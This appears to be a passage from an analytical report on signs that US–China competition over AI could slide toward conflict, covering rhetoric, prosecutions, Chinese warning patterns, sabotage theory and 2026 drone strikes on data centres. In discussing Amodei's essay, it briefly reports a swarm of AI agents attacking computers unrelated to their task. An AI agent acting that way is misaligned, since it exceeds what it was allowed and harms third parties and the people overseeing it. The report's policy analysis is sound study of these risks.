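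China's travel limits on AI researchers resemble the evacuations before the wars of 1973 and 2022, but those came within days or weeks of an attack, whereas the limits have lasted through two years that included a truce and several summits. Beijing's wish to keep talent and technology at home is enough to explain them, and the Manus restrictions ended in a blocked sale rather than a security case. The limits do show that Beijing treats AI researchers as a strategic asset, which would be useful evidence about motive if a conflict began.

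### Signs that would be worth more than a count

At least one American prosecution for Chinese spying or technology theft has become public every year from 2022 to 2026. Because these prosecutions are as regular as major export controls, another indictment would be equally weak evidence of a slide toward conflict, with a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.2. It would raise the estimated probability of a slide from 5% to just under 6% at most.

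Washington has also charged serving Chinese officials for years, although those charges sound much more serious. It indicted five PLA officers for hacking in May 2014. Beijing suspended a working group on cyber issues in protest, but 16 months later Obama and Xi reached their agreement on commercial theft. Charging people who will never appear in court carries little risk, but it would be much riskier to arrest an official who is in the United States, especially one with diplomatic status, because Beijing could immediately do the same to American officials.

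Reciprocal detention is a better sign of a slide toward conflict. Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at Washington's request on 1 December 2018. Nine days later China detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor. Beijing denied a connection, but it released both men in September 2021 as soon as Meng went home. If that was the only clear case in the ten years from 2017 to 2026, the corrected probability in a managed year is 2 in 12, or 17%. If half of all slides would include such an exchange, the likelihood ratio is 3, which would raise a 5% estimate of a slide to 14%. The ratio should be lower if only one business traveller were detained and higher if each side held several of the other's AI researchers or officials.

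Even a dramatic exchange can end without further escalation. In July 2020 the United States closed China's consulate in Houston, calling it a centre of spying, and China closed the American consulate in Chengdu three days later. Neither government went on to close the other's remaining consulates.

A prisoner exchange is stronger evidence of managed rivalry than the lack of one is of a slide toward conflict. In November 2024 China freed three Americans, and Washington released Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer serving 20 years for trying to steal aviation secrets. Giving up a convicted spy is a significant concession and hard to reverse. The exchange also took place five days before a major tightening of chip controls, so it did not depend on calm over AI. But exchanges are rare enough that two years without one would be ordinary. A gap would be a meaningful warning only if a government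 cancelled an agreed exchange or publicly ruled out any more.

The most worrying development in this area would probably be a government order rather than a court case: either country calling its AI researchers and their families home from the other within a few weeks, with no new law or epidemic to explain it. Such an order would disrupt thousands of careers and be almost impossible to hide. It has no precedent in this rivalry, so any ratio is a guess, but it should be at least as high as the 5 suggested for silence on every channel during an AI incident.

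## Rhetoric that treats AI as decisive for national survival

Speeches and strategy papers are more current evidence than court cases, which often concern conduct several years old. They are also the most direct public evidence of motive, because a government is unlikely to fight over AI unless its leaders believe falling behind would be worse than war. But officials and company heads have described AI in dramatic terms throughout years of managed rivalry, so their words are a useful signpost only if an observer works out exactly what they claim and checks whether spending or orders follow.

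### Three claims about AI

A politician who says that a country must win the AI race may mean any of three things:

- Importance: AI matters greatly to the economy and the armed forces.
- Lasting advantage: the country that leads at some point will stay ahead, or gain power that others cannot undo.
- Survival: the nation, or its independence, cannot survive losing.

The claim that AI is important does not alone give leaders a reason to attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that a war would do a country 100 units of harm and that trailing in AI does it 10 units a year. If its leaders expect to catch up in five years, trailing will do 50 units of harm, and even an attack that was certain to succeed would do more harm than it prevented. If they think the gap will never close, the harm from trailing passes 100 units after ten years, and leaders who look that far ahead have a motive to fight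 now. If defeat in AI would destroy the state, which we can count as 1,000 units of harm, even an 11% chance of defeat outweighs the harm of the war. Leaders with a motive might still not attack, because the attack could fail and the rival could retaliate.

The claim that whichever country leads in AI will gain a lasting advantage can frighten either side. An American leader who believes it might want to stop China from overtaking the United States. A Chinese leader who shares that belief, perhaps from hearing American speeches, has at least as much reason to act, because China is behind. Boasts about permanent dominance therefore belong in the record along with expressions of fear.

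Comparing AI to past technology races does not show which claim a speaker means. The Soviet Union lost the race to the Moon in 1969 but lasted another 22 years. CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025) points out that neither Sputnik, the first satellite, nor the Moon landing brought direct military or economic benefits, and that America's decisive nuclear advantage was very short-lived. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the first American test. Although the history the study cites gives little reason to expect a technical lead to last, it urges Washington to seek "decisive technical superiority" over China, mainly on the grounds that Beijing is unlikely to cooperate much.

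### American official texts, 2022–25

Official language about AI has sometimes been a good guide to what Washington would do next. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible". BIS issued its first broad chip controls three weeks later, so the speech was a useful warning of a licensing rule, though not of a military move.

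The best-known call for a crash programme came from the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress but cannot start such a programme itself. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, with multiyear contracts for AI and data-centre companies and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for their supplies. Congress did not create the programme. The original Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb during a world war, so the comparison strongly suggests the lasting-advantage claim. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission offered almost no evidence that China's government was racing to AGI.

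A year later President Trump used the same comparison for a science programme. His order of 24 November 2025 launched the Genesis Mission, which he called comparable to the Manhattan Project in "urgency and ambition". It told the Energy Department to combine scientific data, supercomputers and AI models on a platform for researchers. A search for "Manhattan Project" would return both texts, though only the earlier one is about a race to AGI.

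In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House described a race for "global dominance" and predicted that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. This is mostly a claim that AI is important, but it also implies some lasting advantage, since standards are hard to change once companies have adopted them. The plan contained more than 90 policy actions, and Trump signed orders the same day that included measures to speed up data centre permits and promote American AI exports, none of which looks like preparation for an attack.

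Vice-President JD Vance had made a clearer survival claim two months earlier. Asked in a New York Times interview about pausing AI development, he said that China might not pause, and that Americans could then find themselves "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Yet in December 2025 Trump agreed to let China buy the powerful H200 chip. A government that thought the nation's survival depended on staying ahead in AI would hardly have done that, so that decision is better evidence of what the White House believed than the interview is.

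### The leaders' words in autumn 2026

Trump and Xi used much milder language when they met. At the White House on 24 September, Xi said that the two countries competed in AI but had even more reasons to cooperate, and urged them not to "guard against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). The same article reports that Trump called AI the technology that bears on the future of humanity. Both men said that AI is important, though the words attributed to Trump come from a Chinese state agency that had its own reasons to stress harmony.

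Trump's tone changed within days. By 2 October he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), and had instead announced a voluntary accord with the leaders of six American technology companies. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that might stifle AI, but China's Foreign Ministry also recorded him calling for cooperation on it, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). An observer scoring each speech would have recorded relations improving, worsening and partly recovering within eight weeks, though neither government withdrew from the AI dialogue in that time.

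Counting words also became harder on 29 September, when Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" (The White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Federal agencies must now write "super intelligence", and Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). Researchers normally reserve that term for AI far more capable than any human. A search for it in American documents would therefore suggest that officials had suddenly become preoccupied with such systems, when only the vocabulary had changed. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico as explaining that the order was meant to rebrand the technology amid calls to rein it in, which is a domestic motive.

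Warm words from presidents can be just as misleading about what their governments are doing, as they were around the May summit. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists hostile American acts from that time. Washington had imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. Forty-eight hours before Trump landed, prosecutors also unsealed charges accusing a California mayor of working illegally for Beijing.

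### Chinese plans and the dispute over the race story

Chinese plans describe AI as a strategic technology but put more weight on using it. In its July 2017 AI development plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition and aimed to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo to pursue self-reliance in AI and said AI could be a public good for humanity. The August 2025 "AI Plus" policy aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no date for reaching AGI. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards.

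Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the popular American account misdescribes China's aims. In that account, both states are racing to build superintelligence first because the winner will gain a decisive and permanent advantage. He accepts that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but finds little evidence that the Chinese state has organised such a race. He also warns that if Washington acts as though the first country to build AGI will dominate the other, Beijing will have good reason to start racing, and safety agreements will become harder to reach.

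In reply, William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at CSET, argue from Chinese sources that China does pursue AGI, partly by routes other than large language models, such as AI that learns through the physical world. Critics also note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, set out a path to AI beyond human ability in September 2025, and that a company of that size depends on the state's goodwill. Nor do they find China's focus on using AI reassuring. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that a country with slightly weaker models could still gain the advantage by deploying them faster in its economy and security services.

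Ó hÉigeartaigh is more convincing about published Chinese policy, which closely fits his account. But the CSET work is a reminder that a state can fund several approaches at once and need not announce its most ambitious one. Neither side of this dispute can see what Xi's advisers tell him in private. Because Beijing has rarely claimed that AI will decide lasting advantage or national survival, an authoritative Chinese text making that claim would be more informative than another American one.

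### What the companies say

Company heads cannot order an attack, so an observer should record their statements separately. But company heads can still influence governments, which depend on the companies for much of what they know about AI. Tarun Chhabra, who works on national security policy at Anthropic, said in written testimony to a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap (Chhabra 2025).

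Anthropic's *2028* came out on 14 May 2026, the week Trump visited Beijing. The Decoder, in *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment*, called the timing "no coincidence". Anthropic argues that AI will soon be able to shift the balance of power among nations and that tighter controls might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States. The idea that a country must secure a lead before a window closes is the lasting-advantage claim. Yet the company also hopes for peaceful relations with China and objects to the word "race", because it wrongly implies a finish line after which one side has won for good. These positions are compatible only if the advantage is large but temporary.

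In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow down, because AI was helping to build its own successors and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to its task. He wanted to gain time for safety work without giving up the American lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, contains a more absolute sentence: "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". That sentence could pass for a survival claim on its own, but the measures that accompany it are audits, waiting periods, export controls and talks with Beijing.

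Anthropic promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving AI until 14 days after training it. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the promise wholly inadequate. According to Michael Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026), the company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and its CEO, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require waits of 60 to 90 days. A company that expected disaster from losing a few weeks to China would not delay at all. The pauses suggest that Anthropic thinks the American lead is large enough to give up a little of it, though pauses this short also risk little.

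Calls for caution and calls for tougher controls can support each other. Rhodium Group explains that if AI that builds its successors is so dangerous that its development must be slowed, the United States can safely slow down only if China does too, which makes a case for the strictest possible controls. Jensen Huang, a co-founder of Nvidia, plays down self-improving AI and argues that tighter controls would speed up China's own chip industry. Both positions suit the business interests of the companies that hold them, since Anthropic, which holds the first, competes with Chinese developers, and Nvidia would like to sell to them.

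In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a small advantage in the best models would become military domination, and how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. The second question matters more for predicting war, because Beijing might act on the claim of a lasting advantage even if it is false.

### Chinese warnings before earlier uses of force

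Chinese officials have often warned publicly that they might use force. *China's Forbearance Has Limits* (2013), a study by Paul Godwin and Alice Miller for the US National Defense University, compares Chinese statements before the fighting in Korea in 1950, with India in 1962, with the Soviet Union in 1969 and with Vietnam in 1979. In each case, Beijing moved step by step to blunter threats and more authoritative speakers.

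Chinese official statements follow a fairly formal scale of authority. A statement in the name of the Chinese government ranks above one from the Foreign Ministry, which ranks above a spokesperson's answer to a reporter. In the party newspaper, People's Daily, an editorial outranks an article signed "Commentator", and both outrank an ordinary opinion piece. The wording typically moves from protest to phrases such as "playing with fire", then to warnings that China "cannot stand idly by" or that its restraint has limits. In the gravest warnings, China tells the target not to complain later that nobody warned it.

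| Warning | What followed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 September 1950: Premier Zhou Enlai says China will not tolerate an invasion of its neighbour | Chinese troops enter Korea | 19 days |
| 22 September 1962: People's Daily calls India's conduct intolerable | War with India | 28 days |
| 25 December 1978: People's Daily tells Vietnam that forbearance has limits | Invasion of Vietnam | 54 days |
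| 29 May 2019: People's Daily hints at limits on rare earths and says "don't say we didn't warn you" | No force | – |
| 28 July 2022: Xi tells Biden that those who play with fire will perish by it | Missile drills around Taiwan, but no war | 7 days |

In the three wars, the lead time was roughly three to eight weeks, which is more useful than the years that can pass between an export control and a conflict. The last two rows postdate Godwin and Miller's study, and anyone who took the phrases alone as a sign of war would have been wrong both times. The 2019 text was about trade and was a commentary rather than an editorial, so a reader who applied the scale of authority would have been less worried. Xi's words in 2022 carried the highest authority and did precede a show of force, but not a war.

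Godwin and Miller also studied cases in which China threatened and then held back, including its warnings to Washington over Vietnam in 1965–68. These cases are hard to score because Beijing makes such threats to deter an opponent, so a serious threat that works will look like a false alarm. Some violence also comes without a series of warnings, as in June 2020, when a confrontation between patrols in the Galwan Valley grew into a clash that killed 20 Indian soldiers.

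No comparable series has appeared over AI. Beijing responded to the remote-access rule of November 2026 by complaining of coercion and threatening countermeasures, the usual language of trade disputes. The harshest Chinese warning that month was about Taiwan. Global Times promised "severe punishment" for separatists and wrote that the PLA would "never hesitate to act". Global Times is a state-run tabloid that regularly uses harsher language than the government, so its editorials carry much less weight than those of People's Daily.

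### Predicting war from newspapers

In *Early Warning Signals for War in the News* (2014), Thomas Chadefaux tested whether the language of news coverage changes before wars. He searched a large archive of digitised newspapers for articles that mentioned a country together with words associated with tension, and used them to build a weekly risk index for each country. He compared the index with the wars recorded since 1900 and found that conflict-related news rose sharply before wars began. Using only information available at the time, the method could predict a war within the next few months "with up to 85% confidence", and some warning appeared more than a year before wars between states.

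An accurate method can still produce mostly false alarms, because wars are rare. A hypothetical method might catch 85% of coming wars and wrongly flag 15% of peaceful cases. If it were applied to 100,000 monthly readings from many countries, 100 of them taken just before a war, it would raise 85 correct alarms and about 15,000 false ones. The chance of war after an alarm would be about 0.6%.

Another weakness is that a model may only learn which countries fight often. To address this in *Reading Between the Lines* (2018), Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh used machine learning to sort more than 700,000 articles into topics, which are groups of words that tend to occur together, and then compared each country's coverage with that country's own past. Changes in the topics helped predict when a conflict would start, including in countries that had been peaceful. Both a fall in coverage of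 calm subjects and a rise in coverage of violent ones were informative.

*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022) returned to the question with 4.1 million articles and a more flexible model. News text again helped predict conflict in countries without recent violence, where past conflict is no guide. It remained useful when the paper weighed the cost of false alarms against the damage a war would do. The paper called predicting conflict in these countries the hard problem because so few of them fall into conflict in any year that even a good model must accept many false alarms to catch the ones that do.

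These results show that language can give early warning of conflict, but they apply poorly to the US–China rivalry. Most of the conflicts in Mueller and Rauh's data were within countries. Chadefaux's data included more wars between states, but hardly any between nuclear powers and none that began over a technology like AI. Newspapers also quote officials, so a tension index based on news coverage would partly double-count speeches that an observer had already counted.

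### Why alarming words are common in peacetime

Officials who describe a danger are often asking for money to meet it. The US–China Commission recommended contracts and supply priorities alongside its Manhattan Project comparison, and a milder description would have made a weaker case for both. China's ministries and provinces also compete for funds, and a national plan that calls AI strategic helps them get a share.

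Companies use the same language to win favourable rules. In March 2025, OpenAI told the White House that if Chinese developers could use data freely while American ones could not rely on copyright exemptions, "the race for AI is effectively over". This was both a claim about the outcome of a national contest and an argument about copyright from a company that trained its models on copyrighted text. It helps to ask what the speaker would gain if listeners believed the claim and there were no war.

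Elections also shape this rhetoric. American voters chose a new Congress on 3 November 2026, during a backlash against data centres. In early September, Trump had blamed China for the backlash, though residents disagreed, according to a report in The Star. Within weeks he rebranded AI and rejected joint safety work. Both moves may have been meant mainly for voters.

China's leaders also answer to an audience at home, even without competitive elections. In survey experiments published in 2019, Jessica Chen Weiss and Allan Dafoe found that Chinese citizens disapproved more strongly when their government did nothing after an explicit threat to use force. But respondents approved of bluster (vague threats that came to nothing). Vague tough talk therefore carries little political risk and can even win approval, while an explicit threat puts some of the leadership's standing at risk and deserves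 more weight.

### A measure that an outsider can use

A useful record of each statement includes who made it, its intended audience, which of the three claims it contains, and what spending or orders followed within about three months. Six examples show how the record might look.

| Statement | Authority over force | Main audience | Claim | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sullivan, September 2022 | Advises the president | Policymakers and industry | Importance, perhaps lasting advantage | Chip controls |
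| US–China Commission, November 2024 | None | Congress | Lasting advantage | No programme |
| Vance, May 2025 | Advises the president | American public | Survival | No matching order; H200 sales after seven months |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Issued by the White House | Agencies and industry | Importance, some lasting advantage | Orders on permits and exports |
| Xi, September 2026 | Commands the PLA | Trump and the Chinese public | Importance | AI dialogue and incident channel |
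| Amodei, November 2026 | None | Congress and the public | Lasting advantage | Company waiting periods |

The people with the most authority over the use of military force did not make the strongest claims. Anyone who collected only the most alarming quotations would miss this. Analysts can reduce this risk by choosing a fixed set of texts in advance, such as the commission's annual report, White House strategies, Xi's main speeches on AI and People's Daily editorials, and reading them every year whether or not they make news. Two people should classify each passage separately, from the original language if possible, because claims that AI is important are easily confused with claims that it confers a lasting advantage.

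A direct call for war may reveal little if the speaker lacks authority. In August 1950, a year after the first Soviet atomic test, US Navy Secretary Francis Matthews proposed in a public speech that America be willing to start a war to secure peace. The Truman administration disowned the idea. No order followed, and the administration's response was better evidence of the risk of an American attack than the speech was.

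Another speech about winning the AI race is very weak evidence of a slide toward conflict. In every calendar year from 2022 to 2026, senior American officials have described AI as a contest the country must lead. With the usual small-sample correction, the likelihood ratio for such a speech is at most about 1.2, which would raise a 5% estimated probability of a slide to just under 6%.

A prepared statement by Trump or Xi that the nation could not survive losing in AI would be new. A reasonable guess for its likelihood ratio is about 2, which would raise the estimate to just under 10%. A warning in the name of the Chinese government that demanded an end to some American AI programme and threatened force would justify a higher ratio, perhaps 5, and raise the estimate to about 21%. About the same ratio would apply if an American president declared that controls and talks had failed and that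 China's progress must be stopped by other means. If military orders followed, the estimate should rise again, but only for what the orders add, because a speech and an order that come from the same decision are not independent evidence.

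## Measures to protect or threaten AI facilities

If the United States or China used force to stop the other's AI progress, the likely targets would be data centres, chip factories, power supplies and laboratories. Changes in how governments guard or threaten these places should therefore be the most specific public signs of a conflict over AI. But most protective measures are weak evidence, because attacks on data centres in other wars gave every owner a reason to protect them in 2026. A threat against a named facility would be stronger evidence, and neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have made one.

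### From a feared lead to an attack

In the usual account of how AI competition could cause a war, a government launches a preventive attack because it expects its rival to gain a decisive lead soon. Karl Mueller, of the American research organisation RAND, calls this the most relevant route to conflict in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). For war to break out, the competition must give leaders a reason to use force, and deterrence must fail. A country that already had AGI might also attack to keep its advantage.

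Governments have acted on this reasoning against weak opponents and held back against stronger ones. Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981. In the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme, but they did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964.

Even a frightened government has little reason to attack if the attack would probably fail. In the earlier invented example, defeat in AI does 1,000 units of harm and a war does 100. If defeat is otherwise certain, an attack with a 50% chance of preventing it avoids 500 units of harm on average, which is more than the war causes, but an attack with a 5% chance avoids only 50. AI projects are probably harder to stop than reactors, because a company can copy a trained model to another site. Mueller thinks the size and diversity of the American AI industry already make it difficult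 to attack effectively.

Beijing might also prefer to let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy the results and put them to use faster. Washington, too, could steal a rival's work instead of destroying it, and CNAS recommends preparing to reverse-engineer or steal AGI technology if China gets it first.

The risk of preventive war depends heavily on what leaders believe about AI. In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash set out the variables that could make such a war more likely. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 430* (2025), and concludes that the race makes war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Fully informing politicians about what AI may do could therefore increase the danger, but so could leaving them unprepared.

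James Fearon argues in another chapter of the RAND volume that the fear is exaggerated. He doubts that AGI could make a country highly confident of destroying a well-prepared nuclear force in a first strike, so a country that lost the race could still deter an invasion. Mueller answers that a mistaken belief can start a war as easily as a correct one.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains both countries. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Any state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI should expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. Their example of an escalation ladder has five steps:

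1. Spies read an AI developer's messages and enter its staff's devices.
2. Saboteurs secretly degrade the training of a model or make its chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Armed forces strike those sites physically.
5. The conflict spreads to many data centres at once or to targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes are probably unnecessary, because hacking would usually be enough. To keep the standoff stable, they want each side to spell out its escalation ladder, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that let a rival tell a dangerous project from an ordinary consumer service.

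They also advise against trying to make data centres invulnerable. Burying a very large data centre could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still breach it. Even rumours of such a project might convince a rival that its owner was preparing to dominate.

*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, breaks the prediction that sabotage will restrain both sides into conditions that must all hold. China must fear losing its power and choose sabotage to prevent that, and the United States must then back down rather than risk a world war. With invented figures for illustration, if China had a 60% chance of fearing such a loss, a 50% chance of then attempting sabotage, and a 50% chance of then making the United States back down, all three conditions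 would hold only 15% of the time. The most dangerous cases would be those in which the United States did not back down.

### RAND's objections and its model of sabotage

RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) replied within weeks in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr expanded the case in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also doubts that either would know enough about its rival's progress to justify starting a war, since there is no obvious threshold for when to strike.

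The point about missing thresholds is the stronger of the two. A saboteur could delay one leading project without hitting hundreds of sites, but would still have to know which project mattered and when. Mazarr's confidence also depends on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small, uneven steps. If AI sharply accelerated its own development, leaders might think they could see a deadline. He reports that neither side seems to think this way so far.

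Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, gives a more pessimistic answer using game theory. Root's first model assumes two players, the United States and China, who each choose once. It is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would do best by cooperating but each has a reason to do otherwise. These invented payoffs show the logic, with the American result first in each cell:

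| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US sabotages** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Washington gets a higher payoff from sabotage than from cooperation, whether Beijing cooperates (4 versus 3) or sabotages (2 versus 1). Beijing has the same payoffs, so both sabotage and get 2 each, instead of the 3 each would get if both cooperated.

Root then adds repeated rounds, pre-emptive strikes and the "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, and finds that each makes the rivalry less stable. The result for repeated rounds is a little surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation by letting players punish each other later. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it.

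The conclusion depends heavily on how much a saboteur stands to lose. Suppose that in the table each act of sabotage carried a 25% chance of a crisis that lowered the saboteur's payoff by 8. The average loss of 2 would reduce the payoffs from sabotage to 2 and 0, below the 3 and 1 from cooperation, so both sides would cooperate. Real governments also consist of many people who disagree, and most AI developers are companies. The model shows why sabotage might tempt both governments, but not how likely they are to try it.

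### What players did in Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a RAND exercise called Two Moonshots. Participants advised the US president on how to respond to intelligence that China had started a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for direct government support.

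Participants spent much of their time discussing whether the technical claims were true. To help American companies, they often recommended capital investment and looser energy rules, and suggested giving laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data. Those who feared falling behind China more than AI itself favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing.

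In discussions of an invented crisis, participants who thought AGI would give the first country to build it a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures. This suggests that, to an outsider, emergency orders that skip the usual reviews would be a better sign of official fears than another subsidy for data centres. But six such discussions cannot show how often real officials would choose these orders, especially as participants were told that China was racing.

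### Data centres under attack in 2026

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain when it landed nearby. The Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, considers this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it targeted Amazon's sites.

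Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three zones, far enough apart that one accident should not disable them all. The attack took two of the three Emirati zones offline. Separation works well against fires and power cuts, which rarely happen in two places at once, but an attacker can choose to hit two zones. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 cloud services failed or slowed down. In *Iran's revenge*, Chan (2026) contrasts this local disruption with earlier software faults at Amazon that caused outages worldwide, and points out that the company's guards, fences and cameras are meant to stop intruders rather than missiles.

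A month later, Iran's Revolutionary Guard threatened a facility built specifically for AI. In a video, the Guard showed Stargate, a $30 billion campus under construction for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi, and promised "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI's $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026) reports that the Guard had also named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets". The campus had not been attacked when OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded the threat. Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) took the threat seriously even after a ceasefire, because Iran had already hit commercial data centres.

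Then in October, Ukrainian drones knocked out three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's main internet company, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian ones, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*.

These episodes show that armed forces now treat commercial data centres as targets, and that cheap drones can disable them. But all the attacks came during wars that began for other reasons. Iran was retaliating for an American and Israeli assault, and its strikes also hit airports, ports and residential areas, as Profit's *Amazon's cloud unit says drone strikes damaged UAE, Bahrain facilities* (2026) reports. The Amazon sites ran banking, payments and food delivery, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to stop an American lead in AI.

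The strikes are therefore good evidence of what might happen in a war between the United States and China, but almost no evidence of whether either intends to start one. Mueller expects that in a war over Taiwan, either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or force concessions. But both countries have much more to lose than Iran did, since each could answer a large attack on its territory with nuclear weapons.

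### Why stronger protection can mean opposite things

Concrete walls around a data centre might mean that its owner expects an attack, plans to do something that would provoke one, or wants to make one pointless. RAND researchers recommend protection for the last reason. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would gain little, and that it be able to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr similarly recommends dispersing, concealing and hardening AI sites, alongside formal promises by both countries not to attack each other's AI progress.

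Both sides of this argument appeal to the Cold War. Hendrycks and colleagues point to the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences so that neither superpower could feel safe enough to strike first. Mazarr replies that peace depended on each side having weapons that could survive an attack and be used to retaliate.

The comparison with surviving weapons is imperfect because a buried training centre, unlike a buried missile, would go on building the lead that the rival fears. Mazarr's advice is therefore more convincing for backup power, spare capacity and cloud services than for one enormous, secret training site. Stronger computer security could also have a drawback. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a rival that still wanted to stop them could threaten only missile strikes, and it expects the result to be dangerously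 unstable.

How worrying new protection is depends on what it covers and whether the owner has explained it. A published programme to protect hundreds of sites from drones looks defensive. Military construction around a single training centre, with a refusal to say what it is for, would be more worrying.

### Testing six signs

The table applies the five tests from the first section. The likelihood ratios are rough guesses, except the one for public threats, which is based on a count explained below.

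| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Lead time | Cost of faking | Ordinary causes | Public data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence or hardening | About 1.3 | Months to years | Low for netting, high for burial | Drones, terrorism, insurance | Good for large works |
| Dispersal of computing | About 1 | Years | High, but companies gain from it | Cheap power, reliability | Sites visible, workloads hidden |
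| State custody of a laboratory | About 2 | Months | High | Safety scare, theft, bankruptcy | Good in the US, poor in China |
| Sudden secrecy about models | About 1.5 | Months to years | Moderate | Competition, fear of misuse | Easy to miss |
| Public threat against a named site | About 3.5 | Days to weeks, or none | Low if vague | Deterrence, a war elsewhere | Very good |
| Attributed sabotage | Very high | None before the first attack | Low for a false accusation | Accidents, criminals | Poor at first |

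The wars of 2026 have made air defence and hardening much less useful as signs of how the US–China rivalry is developing. Russia now wants to camouflage its data centres and may move some underground, but only after Ukraine began hitting them (Cawley, *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed*, 2026). In August a San Francisco start-up announced interceptor drones for data centres, airports and power grids (ServerNews, *Impact Drones готовит автономные дроны-перехватчики для защиты ЦОД*, 2026). In November, Rajic's *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too* (2026) urged policymakers to consider physical protection. If American companies buy such defences in 2027, the attacks in the Gulf and Russia will be enough to explain it. Underground data centres also predate these wars; a Swedish internet company opened one in a former nuclear bunker in Stockholm in 2008.

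Dispersal is even harder to interpret. Companies spread computing across several places because no single power grid can supply enough electricity. Since 2022, China has also had a national programme to move data processing to its western provinces, where energy is cheaper. A remote site also fits the advice to keep likely targets away from cities. A sudden move of work out of finished, well-supplied data centres would be more informative, but outsiders can rarely see which computers are training a model.

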